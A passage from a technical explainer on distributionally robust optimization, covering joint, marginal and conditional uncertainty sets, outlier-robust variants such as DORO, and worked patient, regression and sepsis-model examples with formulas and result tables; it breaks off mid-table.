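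The proof relies on the loss having only two values. All mistakes have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by giving some more weight than others, and because f is convex, weighting them equally never increases the divergence. The same holds for correct predictions. The worst case therefore depends on the model only through its error rate. For example, in a total variation ball of radius r, a model that makes any mistakes has a worst-case error rate of R(θ) + r, up to a maximum of 1.

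Two hypothetical classifiers show what this misses. Model A predicts "healthy" for every untested patient and is right about every tested one, so it is wrong only about the 13.5% of patients who are sick and untested. Model B is wrong about a random 20% of each of the four groups. The radius is 0.115, just large enough for the set to include the hospital that tests half of its sick patients.

| | Error at home hospital | Worst case if anything may change | Worst case if only testing rates may change |
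|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 13.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Model B | 20% | 31.5% | 20% |

Model A is worse than model B at the hospital that tests less, but A still ranks first under the joint ball. To raise B's error rate to 31.5%, the adversary has to single out the patients B gets wrong, who are scattered across all four groups, and increase their share of the population. A change in testing policy couldn't select patients by whether B gets them wrong.

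Developers rarely train on the 0-1 loss because it is hard to optimise. They use a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers this case under strong assumptions:

- The model can be any measurable function, and the developer knows P exactly.
- The function f is differentiable, which holds for KL and chi-squared but not for total variation.
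- The loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising its average over all functions gives the classifier with the lowest error rate. It must also depend only on the margin (the product of label and prediction) or treat all classes alike. The logistic, hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses qualify.

DRO then gives the classifier with the lowest error rate on the *training* distribution. More precisely, every DRO solution makes the same predictions as that classifier wherever the worst-case distribution has any probability, and at least one solution matches it everywhere.

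Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms are sick. To make the model predict "healthy" for them, the adversary must give the healthy patients more than 7/3 times the weight of the sick ones. But once the model predicts "healthy", its loss is higher on the sick patients, so the adversary could increase the loss by moving some weight back to them. This also makes the weights more equal, which reduces the divergence. The flipped prediction therefore can't be part of a solution.

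The third theorem drops the assumptions of an unlimited model and perfect knowledge of P. It applies to finite data and any model with a single numerical output, such as a binary classifier, provided that training can use gradients. Any point where DRO training settles is also a point where ordinary training would settle with a steeper loss. The slope of this loss is the original slope multiplied by the adversary's weight, which never decreases as the original loss grows. With KL's exponential weights, for example, DRO behaves like ordinary training on a loss that increases exponentially with ℓ. For standard classification losses, the steeper version is usually calibrated too, so training still aims for the best classifier for the training distribution.

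Hu and colleagues also compared ordinary training with KL-based DRO on twelve classification tasks, using linear models and a radius of 0.5. DRO had a higher average error rate on every task, by 0.1 to 10.5 percentage points. Their first theorem implies that its worst-case error rate can't have been lower either. DRO did achieve the lowest worst-case value of the loss it was trained on, so the optimisation itself worked.

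The theorems leave several cases open. A linear model can't match the best possible classifier everywhere, so a steeper loss may give it a different decision boundary, and the theorems don't rule out that this boundary is better for some shifts. In regression, developers usually train and test with the same loss, which takes many values, so the ranking result doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply when someone needs accurate probabilities as well as correct labels. The diagnostic model and its rival have losses that aren't just 0 or 1, and their ranking does reverse in the joint ball.

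The proofs also require that the adversary can reweight each example freely. In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary moves examples, so their distance from the decision boundary matters as well. Hu and colleagues' fix is to give all examples in a user-specified group the same weight, but their theorems do not hold for the resulting uncertainty set.

### Outliers and wrong labels

A patient's loss can be high because the model performs badly on their group, in which case DRO should protect them, or because someone entered the wrong diagnosis. An adversary based only on losses can't distinguish between these cases.

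Suppose 2% of the records have wrong labels and the developer trains with CVaR at β = 0.1. A good model has a high loss on most of these records because it predicts the true label, and this loss rises as the model improves. If they all fall in the tenth of records with the highest loss, they get ten times their usual weight and make up 20% of the total training weight.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records using ordinary training, CVaR DRO and chi-squared DRO. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and for the worst-off of four demographic groups. Their accuracy also jumped up and down during training, although their losses fell steadily.

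The researchers then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 records were gone. DRO became accurate and stable on the rest. This can also remove hard but genuine cases, so the improvement might partly reflect an easier dataset. The researchers got more convincing evidence by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. Ordinary training did only slightly worse, but both DRO methods did much worse.

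Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of each training batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, training skips the 1% of examples with the highest losses and uses roughly the next 10%. Besides COMPAS, they tested it on CelebA (162,770 photographs of faces, labelled by hair colour) and CivilComments (269,038 online comments, some of them toxic). The table gives accuracy in the worst-off group.

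| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO scored higher than the corresponding DRO method every time, though some differences are within the margin of error. It still lowers average accuracy, which on CelebA was 95.0% with ordinary training, 83.9% with chi-squared DRO and 82.2% with the DORO version. It was also still less stable than ordinary training. The researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose the final models and found no satisfactory way of choosing without them.

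The CelebA results also suggest that the theoretically safe set is too large. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a density ratio cap that is certain to cover every group needs β = 0.008. All the methods did best with a much larger β, and therefore a much smaller set. The best value for both versions of DORO was 0.25.

Filtering may discard the people DRO should protect. In one CelebA experiment the best ε was 0.005, so the filter removed five examples in every thousand, and the smallest group makes up only about eight in every thousand. Setting ε well requires some idea of how many records are wrong, which can't be inferred from the losses alone.

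Outliers cause a different problem for Wasserstein balls, because a few records a long way from the rest can put the true distribution outside the ball. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, note that in simple regression problems, corrupted data can make the standard method's excess loss (its loss above that of the best model) arbitrarily large. They measure distance after removing the share ε of probability that is most expensive to move, and they also limit the spread of the distributions in the set. For d-dimensional data with bounded covariance, the excess loss is then at most a constant times

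$$L\left(\rho + \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

where ρ is the Wasserstein radius and L is the steepest slope of the best model's loss. If 1% of the data is corrupt, the square root is 0.1 for one variable and 1 for a hundred. The bound improves if the loss depends on only a few combinations of the variables.

Later work has extended both ideas. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a DORO-style filter to a smoother form of DRO that averages over distributions instead of taking the worst one. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, measure the distance between two distributions by how much they differ in the losses of the available decisions, so differences that don't affect any of those losses don't count. They report strong results on new data in a regression task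 with corrupted records.

### When a broad set makes sense

Most of these objections don't apply to a ball that only allows for sampling error. In a small sample, the disease rate, the testing rates and everything else can be wrong at once, so the user can't safely hold any factor fixed. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) treats the uncertainty set as a confidence set, built to contain the unknown distribution despite limited data. Hu and colleagues' result is good news here, because the user wants the best classifier for the distribution behind the training data.

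*From Data to Decisions* (2017) shows that with a KL ball of radius r, the probability that the true expected cost exceeds the predicted worst case falls exponentially with the number of records, at a rate of at least r. For r = 0.01 and 1,000 records, this probability is roughly e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%. A larger radius makes the prediction more reliable but more pessimistic, and the paper proves that DRO achieves the best possible balance between reliability and pessimism.

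A broad set is also reasonable when nobody knows what will change. Developers often don't know which groups a model serves badly, or lack the data to identify their members. To set a density ratio cap, they only need to know the size of the smallest group. If every group has a share of at least β, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR_β. On CelebA, this kind of training raised accuracy in the worst-off group by more than 12 percentage points without using group labels to fit the model.

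Experts can also miss the shift that matters. In *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that an American online retailer built to predict which customers would stop buying, using data from before its first "buy one, get two free" promotion. In that data, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave than other customers, but in later data they were less likely to leave. The model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks customers by risk (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.729 to 0.676. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would have excluded this change from the uncertainty set.

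Duan and colleagues liken robust training to buying insurance, because the model gives up a little accuracy in normal conditions for protection in bad ones. They warn that a model trained against too broad a set may fit the data poorly, while too narrow a set may leave out the shifts that matter.

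## How can the set be limited to changes in the inputs?

A ball around the joint distribution is too broad for a user who expects only covariate shift, because it also contains distributions in which the label's relation to the inputs has changed. Marginal DRO, proposed by Duchi and colleagues, excludes those distributions. The adversary may pick any subpopulation with a share of at least β, as under a density ratio cap, but it must choose by the inputs X alone. It can select more elderly patients, for example, but it can't single out those the model misdiagnosed.

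### The worst case over inputs

Everyone with the same inputs gets the same weight w(X), so only their average loss matters. Call this conditional average μ(X) = E[ℓ | X]. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,\mu(X)], \qquad 0 \le w(X) \le \tfrac{1}{\beta},\quad \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)] = 1$$

This is the density ratio cap problem with μ(X) in place of ℓ, so the same argument gives its dual:

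$$\sup_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,\mu(X)] = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\right]\right\} = \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\mu(X))$$

The worst-case loss is the average over the share β of the population whose inputs have the highest conditional average loss, μ(X). It never exceeds the joint bound, CVaR_β(ℓ), because (μ(X) − η)₊ is at most the average of (ℓ − η)₊ among people with inputs X. The two are equal if the inputs determine the loss.

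In the patient example, suppose the test order is the only input. The average loss is 0.316 for untested patients and 0.381 for tested ones. With β = 0.5, the adversary selects the tested half, and the worst-case loss is 0.381. The joint adversary reaches 0.543 by singling out sick untested patients. An adversary that can select only by test order can't do that, because selecting more untested patients also brings in healthy ones, on whom the model does well.

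Marginal DRO can also change the ranking of classifiers, which Hu and colleagues proved impossible in a joint ball. Suppose model A misdiagnoses all sick untested patients, and model B misdiagnoses a random 20% of every group. With β = 0.5, their joint worst-case error rates are 27% and 40%, which ranks A first, as their ordinary error rates do. If the adversary can reweight patients only by whether a test was ordered, the rates are 27% and 20%, and B ranks first.

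The drawback is that a conditional average can hide rare disasters. If one in a hundred people with the same inputs suffers a huge loss, marginal DRO counts only the average of the hundred. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) keeps the CVaR of the whole loss, so that a large enough share of high losses counts wherever it occurs. (Confusingly, it calls this joint version the "marginal CVaR".)

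### A regression example

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts Y as θX, using absolute error as the loss. In 15% of the data, X lies between −1 and 0, and Y is exactly −X. In the other 85%, X lies between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus standard normal noise. Setting θ to −1 fits the first group perfectly. The best θ for the second group is 1, but the noise still leaves an average loss of 0.80.

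They describe ordinary training as choosing a slope of 1, with an average loss of 1 on the left, and put the most even model near 0. Working out the best slopes from their formula, with β = 0.15, gives less extreme answers:

| Method | Slope | Average loss, left | Average loss, right | Worst 15% by inputs | Worst 15% by individual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
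| Joint DRO | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| Marginal DRO | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.93 |

Ordinary training mostly follows the right-hand group because it is larger, and joint DRO follows it even more closely. Only 13% of the points that the joint adversary selects against the ordinary line are on the left, and the rest are right-hand points with unusually large noise. The marginal adversary averages over the noise at each value of X, so half of the points it selects are on the left, and marginal DRO moves the line towards the left-hand group.

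The three lines have similar worst-case losses when only the inputs can shift, but the joint bound on each line is much higher. A user who expects covariate shift but relies on the joint bound would think the ordinary line's loss could reach 1.87, when the true limit is 1.04.

### Estimating an average from one label

Nobody observes μ(X) directly. Most patients have a combination of inputs that no other patient in the data shares, and each patient has only one outcome. The obvious estimate of μ(X) is therefore the observed loss, but using it turns the calculation back into joint DRO.

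If people supply the labels, a developer can ask several annotators about each input and average the losses. For n inputs with m labels each and losses between 0 and M, Duchi and colleagues prove that the error in a fixed model's worst-case loss is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\frac{M}{\beta\sqrt{\min(m,n)}}$$

The smaller of the number of inputs and the number of labels per input limits the guarantee, so ten labels for each of 10,000 inputs give no better guarantee than ten labels for each of ten inputs.

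A hospital can't observe the same patient a hundred times. For such data the researchers assume that similar inputs have similar average losses, with μ changing by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The developer then solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta,\,B\ge 0}\ \eta + \frac{1}{\beta}\max\left\{\epsilon,\ \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big(\ell_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(B_{ij}-B_{ji}) - \eta\Big)_+^2\right]^{1/2} + \frac{L}{\epsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|X_i-X_j\|\,B_{ij}\right\}$$

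Here ε is a small tolerance, and B_ij is the amount of loss that record i passes to record j, with a penalty that increases with the distance between them. Suppose two patients have almost identical inputs and losses of 0.1 and 0.9. They can share the loss with little penalty, so that each counts as 0.5. If all of a patient's neighbours have high losses, sharing doesn't help, and the model has to improve for those patients. With L = 0, sharing has no penalty and the method reduces to ordinary training. As L goes to infinity, the penalty becomes too large for any sharing and the method becomes joint DRO.

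The square makes the result an upper bound on the marginal worst case, since a root mean square is at least as large as a mean. The general version uses a power p between 1 and 2. A lower p gives a tighter bound but a slower guarantee, because for d inputs the estimation error shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$$

With p = 2 and ten inputs, halving this error takes 2,048 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary training or joint DRO. However, the estimate becomes a valid upper bound at the faster rate of n^(−1/4), whatever the number of inputs. So with many inputs, the method is more likely to overstate the worst case than to understate it.

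Marginal DRO performed better in simulations than the theory suggests. Duchi and colleagues extended the regression example to as many as 50 inputs and measured the loss on the worst 5% of the population. With up to ten inputs, marginal DRO was substantially better than the other methods from about 500 samples. With 50 inputs, it did worse than joint DRO at 100 samples but better than both other methods above 1,000. They trained with β = 0.3 although the minority's true share was 0.15, and the loss stayed within 1.2 times that of the best possible model for every group size they tested.

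### Do the trained models do better?

Duchi and colleagues tested marginal DRO on three real datasets. In the first, a model predicts how similar two words are in meaning. Thirteen people had rated each pair from 0 to 10, so the researchers could estimate conditional averages well. They trained on 1,989 individual ratings with β = 0.3. All the methods had a low average error, but on roughly the worst 5% of word pairs, ordinary training did barely better than random guessing. Joint DRO cut that error by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further.

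In the second, they trained linear models to predict quality scores for 1,500 red wines and tested them on white wines. White wines aren't a subpopulation of red ones, so the theory gives no guarantee for this test. Marginal DRO still had a lower loss than the other two methods on all white wines and on the worst-off groups of every size tested. This held for values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300.

The third dataset was COMPAS, on which joint DRO also performed badly in Zhai and colleagues' tests. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers with β = 0.4 on 100 random splits of the data. For each of seven attributes, they compared the error rates for people with and without it and recorded the higher one.

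| Attribute | Ordinary training | Joint DRO (p = 1) | Marginal DRO (L = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6% | +5.1 | −1.8 |

The last two columns give the change from ordinary training in percentage points. Marginal DRO's gains are small, with margins of error of about one point, and the group with the highest error rate gained nothing. The researchers mention a three-point improvement between young and old, but their own table doesn't support it. It is clearer that joint DRO did harm and that marginal DRO mostly avoided it. The researchers doubt that covariate shift holds for reoffending, so this dataset fits the method least well.

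### Evaluating a finished model

Training is expensive because B has an entry for every pair of records, or 100 million entries for 10,000 records. Evaluating a fixed model is much easier, as Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) show in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. The user chooses the attributes Z by which the adversary may select people. The method then has three steps:

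1. On one part of the data, fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from Z.
2. On the rest, compute the CVaR of the predicted losses.
3. Add a correction for errors in those predictions, which is the average of actual minus predicted loss over the group selected as worst.

The parts then swap roles, and the user averages the results. The correction lets the error in this average shrink at the usual rate of n^(−1/2), even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, earlier used a similar approach to find the smallest benefit that a treatment might have in any large enough subpopulation.

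Li, Namkoong and Xia applied their method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. A simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives, including for the worst 5% of patients. But all four models did badly on that 5%, with losses up to six times the average.

They also compared four image classifiers that sort satellite photographs into 62 types of land use. Using only photographs taken up to 2013, they calculated each model's worst-case loss over subpopulations defined by details such as region, year and cloud cover. CLIP WiSE-FT, a model pre-trained on 400 million captioned images, had the lowest worst-case loss, and results on later photographs supported choosing it.

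| Model | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

Someone choosing by average loss would have picked the DenseNet with invariant training, which was the least accurate overall on the later photographs.

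### Letting only some inputs change

Even marginal DRO may be too cautious if only one or two inputs are likely to shift. Duchi and colleagues give the example of image datasets that come mostly from western Europe and the United States, when the model should work equally well elsewhere. The user can split the inputs into location X₁ and everything else X₂, then treat X₁ as the input and (X₂, Y) as the label. The adversary can now change only how common each location is, and the worst-case loss becomes

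$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X_1]\right)$$

This is never higher than the bound for all inputs, and it is easier to estimate because many records share a location. With 10,000 photographs spread evenly over 50 regions, each region's average uses 200 photographs, and the user does not have to assume smoothness.

But this requires a stronger assumption about what stays fixed, because within each location both the mix of images and their relation to the labels must stay the same. (Keeping location fixed while other inputs change needs a conditional set, and a causal graph can help to decide which inputs belong in X₁.) Reweighting also can't produce a location missing from the data. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (2023) makes the same point about experiments, where researchers can't adjust for country if the original study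 and its replication took place in different countries.

Choosing too few attributes can hide the people for whom a model performs worst. In the warfarin data, Li, Namkoong and Xia found that errors varied far more between combinations of age and race than between groups defined by age or race alone. Their method can use any number of attributes, as well as the label. For the satellite images, adding the label significantly raised the worst-case loss.

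They suggest setting β from a group that the user wants to protect. To cover patients aged 50 or over of every race, for example, the user would set β to the share of the smallest racial group in that age range, which is 5% in the warfarin data.

### What if the label's relation to the inputs changes?

If covariate shift doesn't hold, the bound can fail. In the patient example with β = 0.5, marginal DRO bounds the loss at 0.381, but the loss is 0.4175 at the hospital that tests only half of its sick patients. The set allows that hospital's share of untested patients, 61.5%, but the bound fails because those patients are more likely to be sick.

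Real data suggest that the relationship between inputs and outcome often changes too. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. They predicted each site's result from another site's data, adjusting for inputs such as age, gender, education and political ideology. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than intervals that ignored the shift. They also cite welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in measured inputs explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

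A user with unlabelled records from the new site doesn't need a worst case over inputs, because the new mix of inputs is known. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) bounds the error of a model trained for such a site. But this approach also assumes covariate shift, and Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that nobody can test that assumption directly without labels from the new site. They estimate how a model will perform at a new hospital when the original hospital has outcomes only for patients whose clinicians ordered a test. In their simulations, every estimator became more biased as the relation between inputs and label changed.

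Once labels arrive from the new site, users can check. Some recent methods do this in different ways:

- *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) tests whether Y given X is the same in two populations whose inputs differ.
- *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) measures the size of the change. It matches inputs across the two populations by the cheapest transport plan and compares the label distributions of each matched pair.
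- *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the inputs responsible for the change.
- *WATCH* (2025) monitors a deployed model. Its alarm can mean either that Y given X has changed or that the estimated density ratio for the inputs is wrong, so someone still has to find out which.

### Allowing for unmeasured causes

Duchi and colleagues' own answer is to allow a limited change. Let C be an unmeasured variable, such as income in the reoffending example, that affects the label and varies between groups. They assume that knowing C would change the average loss for any given inputs by at most δ:

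$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X, C]\,\right| \le \delta$$

If the adversary may select people by C as well as X, the worst-case loss can rise by at most δ. At the under-testing hospital, the average loss for untested patients is 0.425 instead of 0.316. A user would need a δ of at least 0.109 to cover that hospital, which would raise the bound from 0.381 to at least 0.490.

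In the training method, δ adds a penalty for passing loss between records, even when their inputs are identical. The method is marginal DRO when δ = 0 and joint DRO when δ is very large. In a simulation with an unmeasured variable, assuming a larger δ generally helped when that variable had a stronger effect. Joint DRO and ordinary training both did worse.

*Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022) instead limits the change in the label's distribution. For any inputs, each label may become between 1/Γ and Γ times as likely. Untested patients are about 1.5 times as likely to be sick at the under-testing hospital as at the home one, so Γ would have to be at least that large.

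Data from the home hospital can't determine either δ or Γ. Jin and colleagues measured the shift in the inputs and the shift in the outcome given the inputs, each in units of its own standard deviation, and found that the second was usually smaller. A researcher who can see only the new site's inputs could therefore use their shift as a rough limit on the shift in the outcome given the inputs. Prediction intervals based on this limit had valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

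The pattern comes from replications in which every site tried to follow the same procedure, so the differences between sites were mostly small and accidental. Jin and colleagues don't expect it to hold if, for example, one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people. It probably also doesn't apply when a hospital deliberately changes its testing policy.

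## How can one conditional distribution change while the rest stays fixed?

The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues lets the adversary change only P(W | Z), the distribution of the mutable variables W given the immutable variables Z. This can represent a new testing policy, which covariate shift can't do because it lets the share of sick patients change along with the number of tests. The user chooses W, Z and a proportion β. The adversary then finds the subpopulation of size β with the highest average loss. It can select people only by W and Z, and must keep the distribution of Z the same as in the whole population.

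### The worst case within each group

Let μ(W, Z) be the average loss of people with given values of W and Z, and let h(W, Z) be the fraction of them that the adversary selects. The worst-case loss is

$$\sup_{0\le h\le 1}\ \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P\left[h(W,Z)\mid Z\right]=\beta$$

The constraint forces the adversary to take the same share β from every value of Z. In the patient example, Z is disease status and W is the test order. With β = 0.5, the adversary takes half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones, so the disease rate can't change. If the constraint fixed only the overall size of the subpopulation, the adversary could fill it mostly with sick patients.

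The ratio h/β is the density ratio, so this is the density ratio cap again, applied separately at each value of Z. The dual therefore has the same form as before, except that the single number η becomes a function of Z:

$$\inf_{\eta(\cdot)}\ \mathbb{E}_P\left[\eta(Z)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z)\big)_+\right]$$

The best η(Z) is a conditional quantile, the level of μ that separates the worst share β of patients with that value of Z from the rest. For β = 0.5, it is 0.3 among the sick and 0.1 among the healthy. The worst-case loss is then 0.3 + 2 × 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.624 among the sick and 0.1 + 2 × 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.37 among the healthy. Half of the patients are sick, so the overall worst-case loss is the average of the two, 0.497.

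| β | Joint worst case | Patients who are sick (joint) | Conditional worst case | Sick patients tested (conditional) | Healthy patients tested (conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.349 | 50% | 0.349 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 0.431 | 67% | 0.398 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.543 | 73% | 0.497 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.27 | 0.750 | 50% | 0.750 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.135 | 0.900 | 100% | 0.750 | 0% | 100% |

At β = 0.135, the joint adversary selects only sick untested patients, and the loss is 0.9. The conditional adversary must keep half of its subpopulation healthy, so its worst choice combines sick untested patients with healthy tested ones, for an average loss of 0.75. The two adversaries agree at β = 0.27 only because the worst 27% of patients happen to be half sick and half healthy.

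The earlier sets are special cases. If Z is empty and W contains every variable, the method gives the joint density ratio cap. If Z is empty and W is the inputs X, it gives marginal DRO. With Z = X and W = Y, the inputs keep their distribution and only the distribution of the label given the inputs changes. Moving a variable from W to Z never enlarges the set, so for the same β the conditional worst case is never higher than the joint one.

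### Estimating the worst case from data

With two disease states and two test orders, μ and η are just a few averages. Real immutable variables may include age and medical history, so the evaluator has to estimate both functions with machine learning. The procedure resembles the one for marginal shifts, with a second fitted function added:

1. As before, set one part of the data aside and use the rest to fit a model μ̂ of the loss, this time from W and Z.
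2. On the same records, fit a second model η̂ that predicts, from Z alone, the level that a share β of the predicted losses exceed. This is quantile regression.
3. In the part set aside, select every record whose μ̂ is above its η̂.
4. Repeat with each part in turn, and average the following over all records, where ĥ is 1 for selected records and 0 for the others:

$$\hat\eta+\tfrac{1}{\beta}(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+ +\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\hat h\,(\ell-\hat\mu)$$

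Cross-fitting sets parts of the data aside so that neither function is fitted to the losses it is used to judge. Suppose β = 0.5 and μ̂ is 0.8 for sick untested patients when their true average loss is 0.9. The first two terms then give 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3 for each of them instead of 1.5. The last term, the correction, adds twice the gap between actual and predicted loss. This adds 0.2 on average, which makes up the difference.

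Small errors in η̂ need no correction. If η̂ is slightly too high, the first term rises by the size of the error, and the second falls by 1/β times the error for each selected record. About a fraction β of the records are selected, so the two changes nearly cancel.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks at the usual rate of N^(−1/2) for N records, and that the estimate is approximately normal, which gives confidence intervals. The largest errors of μ̂ and η̂ need to shrink only slightly faster than N^(−1/3), a rate at which halving the error takes eight times the data instead of four. The proof also assumes that the loss doesn't have too heavy a tail, and that the values of μ vary continuously around the quantile, so that few people sit exactly on the boundary.

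A yes-or-no variable such as a test order violates that last assumption. At β = 0.5, all sick tested patients are tied at a predicted loss of 0.3, and the adversary needs only some of them. Adding a small random number between 0 and ε to each predicted loss breaks the ties and changes the worst-case loss by at most ε.

A small β requires a lot of data. The variance formula contains the factor 1/β², but it applies to only about a fraction β of the records, so for a bounded loss the variance grows roughly as 1/β. With 10,000 records and β = 0.05, the estimate depends mostly on about 500 people. These people must also be spread across all values of Z, because the adversary takes 5% of the people at each value.

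### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data came from 278,947 emergency department encounters over four years at one hospital, Hospital A, where 2.1% of encounters involved sepsis. They kept 10,000 for evaluation and trained on the rest. They treated laboratory test orders as mutable and sepsis status, age and gender as immutable. They used the 0-1 loss.

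They tested two random forests: a "classical" one trained in the ordinary way, and a "robust" one produced by a causal method meant to keep its predictions stable when ordering habits change.

To give β a clinical meaning, they converted it into the highest ordering rate that the set allows. Clinicians at Hospital A ordered the test for 11% of patients, so this maximum is 0.11/β. Domain experts thought that no hospital would test more than about half of its patients, which corresponds to a β of 0.21.

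Data from Hospital B, a second hospital in the same network, allowed a check of the predicted worst case. Its 96,574 encounters came from a similar population (39% women against 42%, with nearly the same age distribution), but its clinicians ordered the test for 23% of patients. The published comparison uses the predicted worst case at β = 0.39. Another version of the paper uses β = 0.47, where 0.11/β reaches 23%, and reports that the classical model's accuracy at Hospital B nearly equalled the predicted worst case. A smaller β gives a larger set, so the worst case at 0.39 is at least as pessimistic.

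This is encouraging, but it is one model at one hospital. A bound doesn't have to be close to the actual result, and nobody chose Hospital B's ordering habits to hurt the model. The higher rate of sepsis at Hospital B, 2.8%, may also have lowered the model's accuracy, although the method assumes that the disease rate stays fixed. Someone who never diagnosed sepsis would be right 97.9% of the time at Hospital A and 97.2% at Hospital B. This 0.7-point difference matters because the researchers note that small changes in accuracy represent large changes in practical performance when a disease is this rare.

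The evidence for the robust model is mixed. In the version that uses β = 0.47, it beat the classical model at almost every β. It was also more accurate than never diagnosing sepsis across the whole plausible range of β, while the classical model was less accurate than that baseline once β fell below 0.35. In the published version, the robust model's advantage was statistically significant only when β was 0.1 or less, well outside the range the experts considered plausible.

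The choice of set affected this comparison. When the adversary could change test orders, demographics and sepsis status together, both models fell below the standard after even minor shifts, and their worst-case accuracies were almost identical. A reviewer using that set would have rejected both models, with no reason to prefer either. In another test, letting the inputs shift freely with β = 0.6 gave a worst-case population with a very different age distribution, while changing only test orders left the age distribution unchanged.

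The researchers also compared the classical model with qSOFA, a simple score that clinicians calculate from breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. They measured the accuracy of both on the classical model's worst subpopulations. This favours qSOFA, because the adversary chose those patients to make the classical model fail. The classical model was still significantly more accurate at every β.

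In the worst-case subpopulations, the link between having sepsis and having a test order got weaker as β got smaller. The classical model would therefore do worse at a hospital that tests widely instead of selectively, although even doubling the ordering rate reduced its accuracy little. A developer could warn buyers about this weakness.

### Training against a conditional change

Subbaswamy and colleagues only evaluate finished models. *Learning from a Biased Sample* trains against a conditional change, for the case in which the inputs are immutable and the label is mutable. Its motivating example is an online health survey whose respondents differ from other people in ways that nobody measured. The limit is again the factor Γ on each label's probability given the inputs. The developer replaces the loss ℓ with

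$$\tfrac{1}{\Gamma}\,\ell+\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\Gamma}\right)a(X)+\left(\Gamma-\tfrac{1}{\Gamma}\right)\big(\ell-a(X)\big)_+$$

and trains two neural networks together, one for the predictions and one for a(X), which plays the part of η(Z). With Γ = 2, the worst third of outcomes for each X get double weight and the others get half. If the model is flexible enough to fit each X separately, the best predictions don't depend on how common each X is. The developer therefore needn't know the new mix of inputs.

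A small example from the paper shows why a joint set can give the wrong kind of protection. X is 1 for three-quarters of people and 0 for the rest. Y is 10 or −10 when X = 1, and 4 or −4 when X = 0. In both cases, the positive value has probability 2/3. The loss is squared error. The table uses the paper's formulas with Γ = 1.5.

| | Ordinary training | Robust to conditional change | Robust to joint change |
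|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for X = 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
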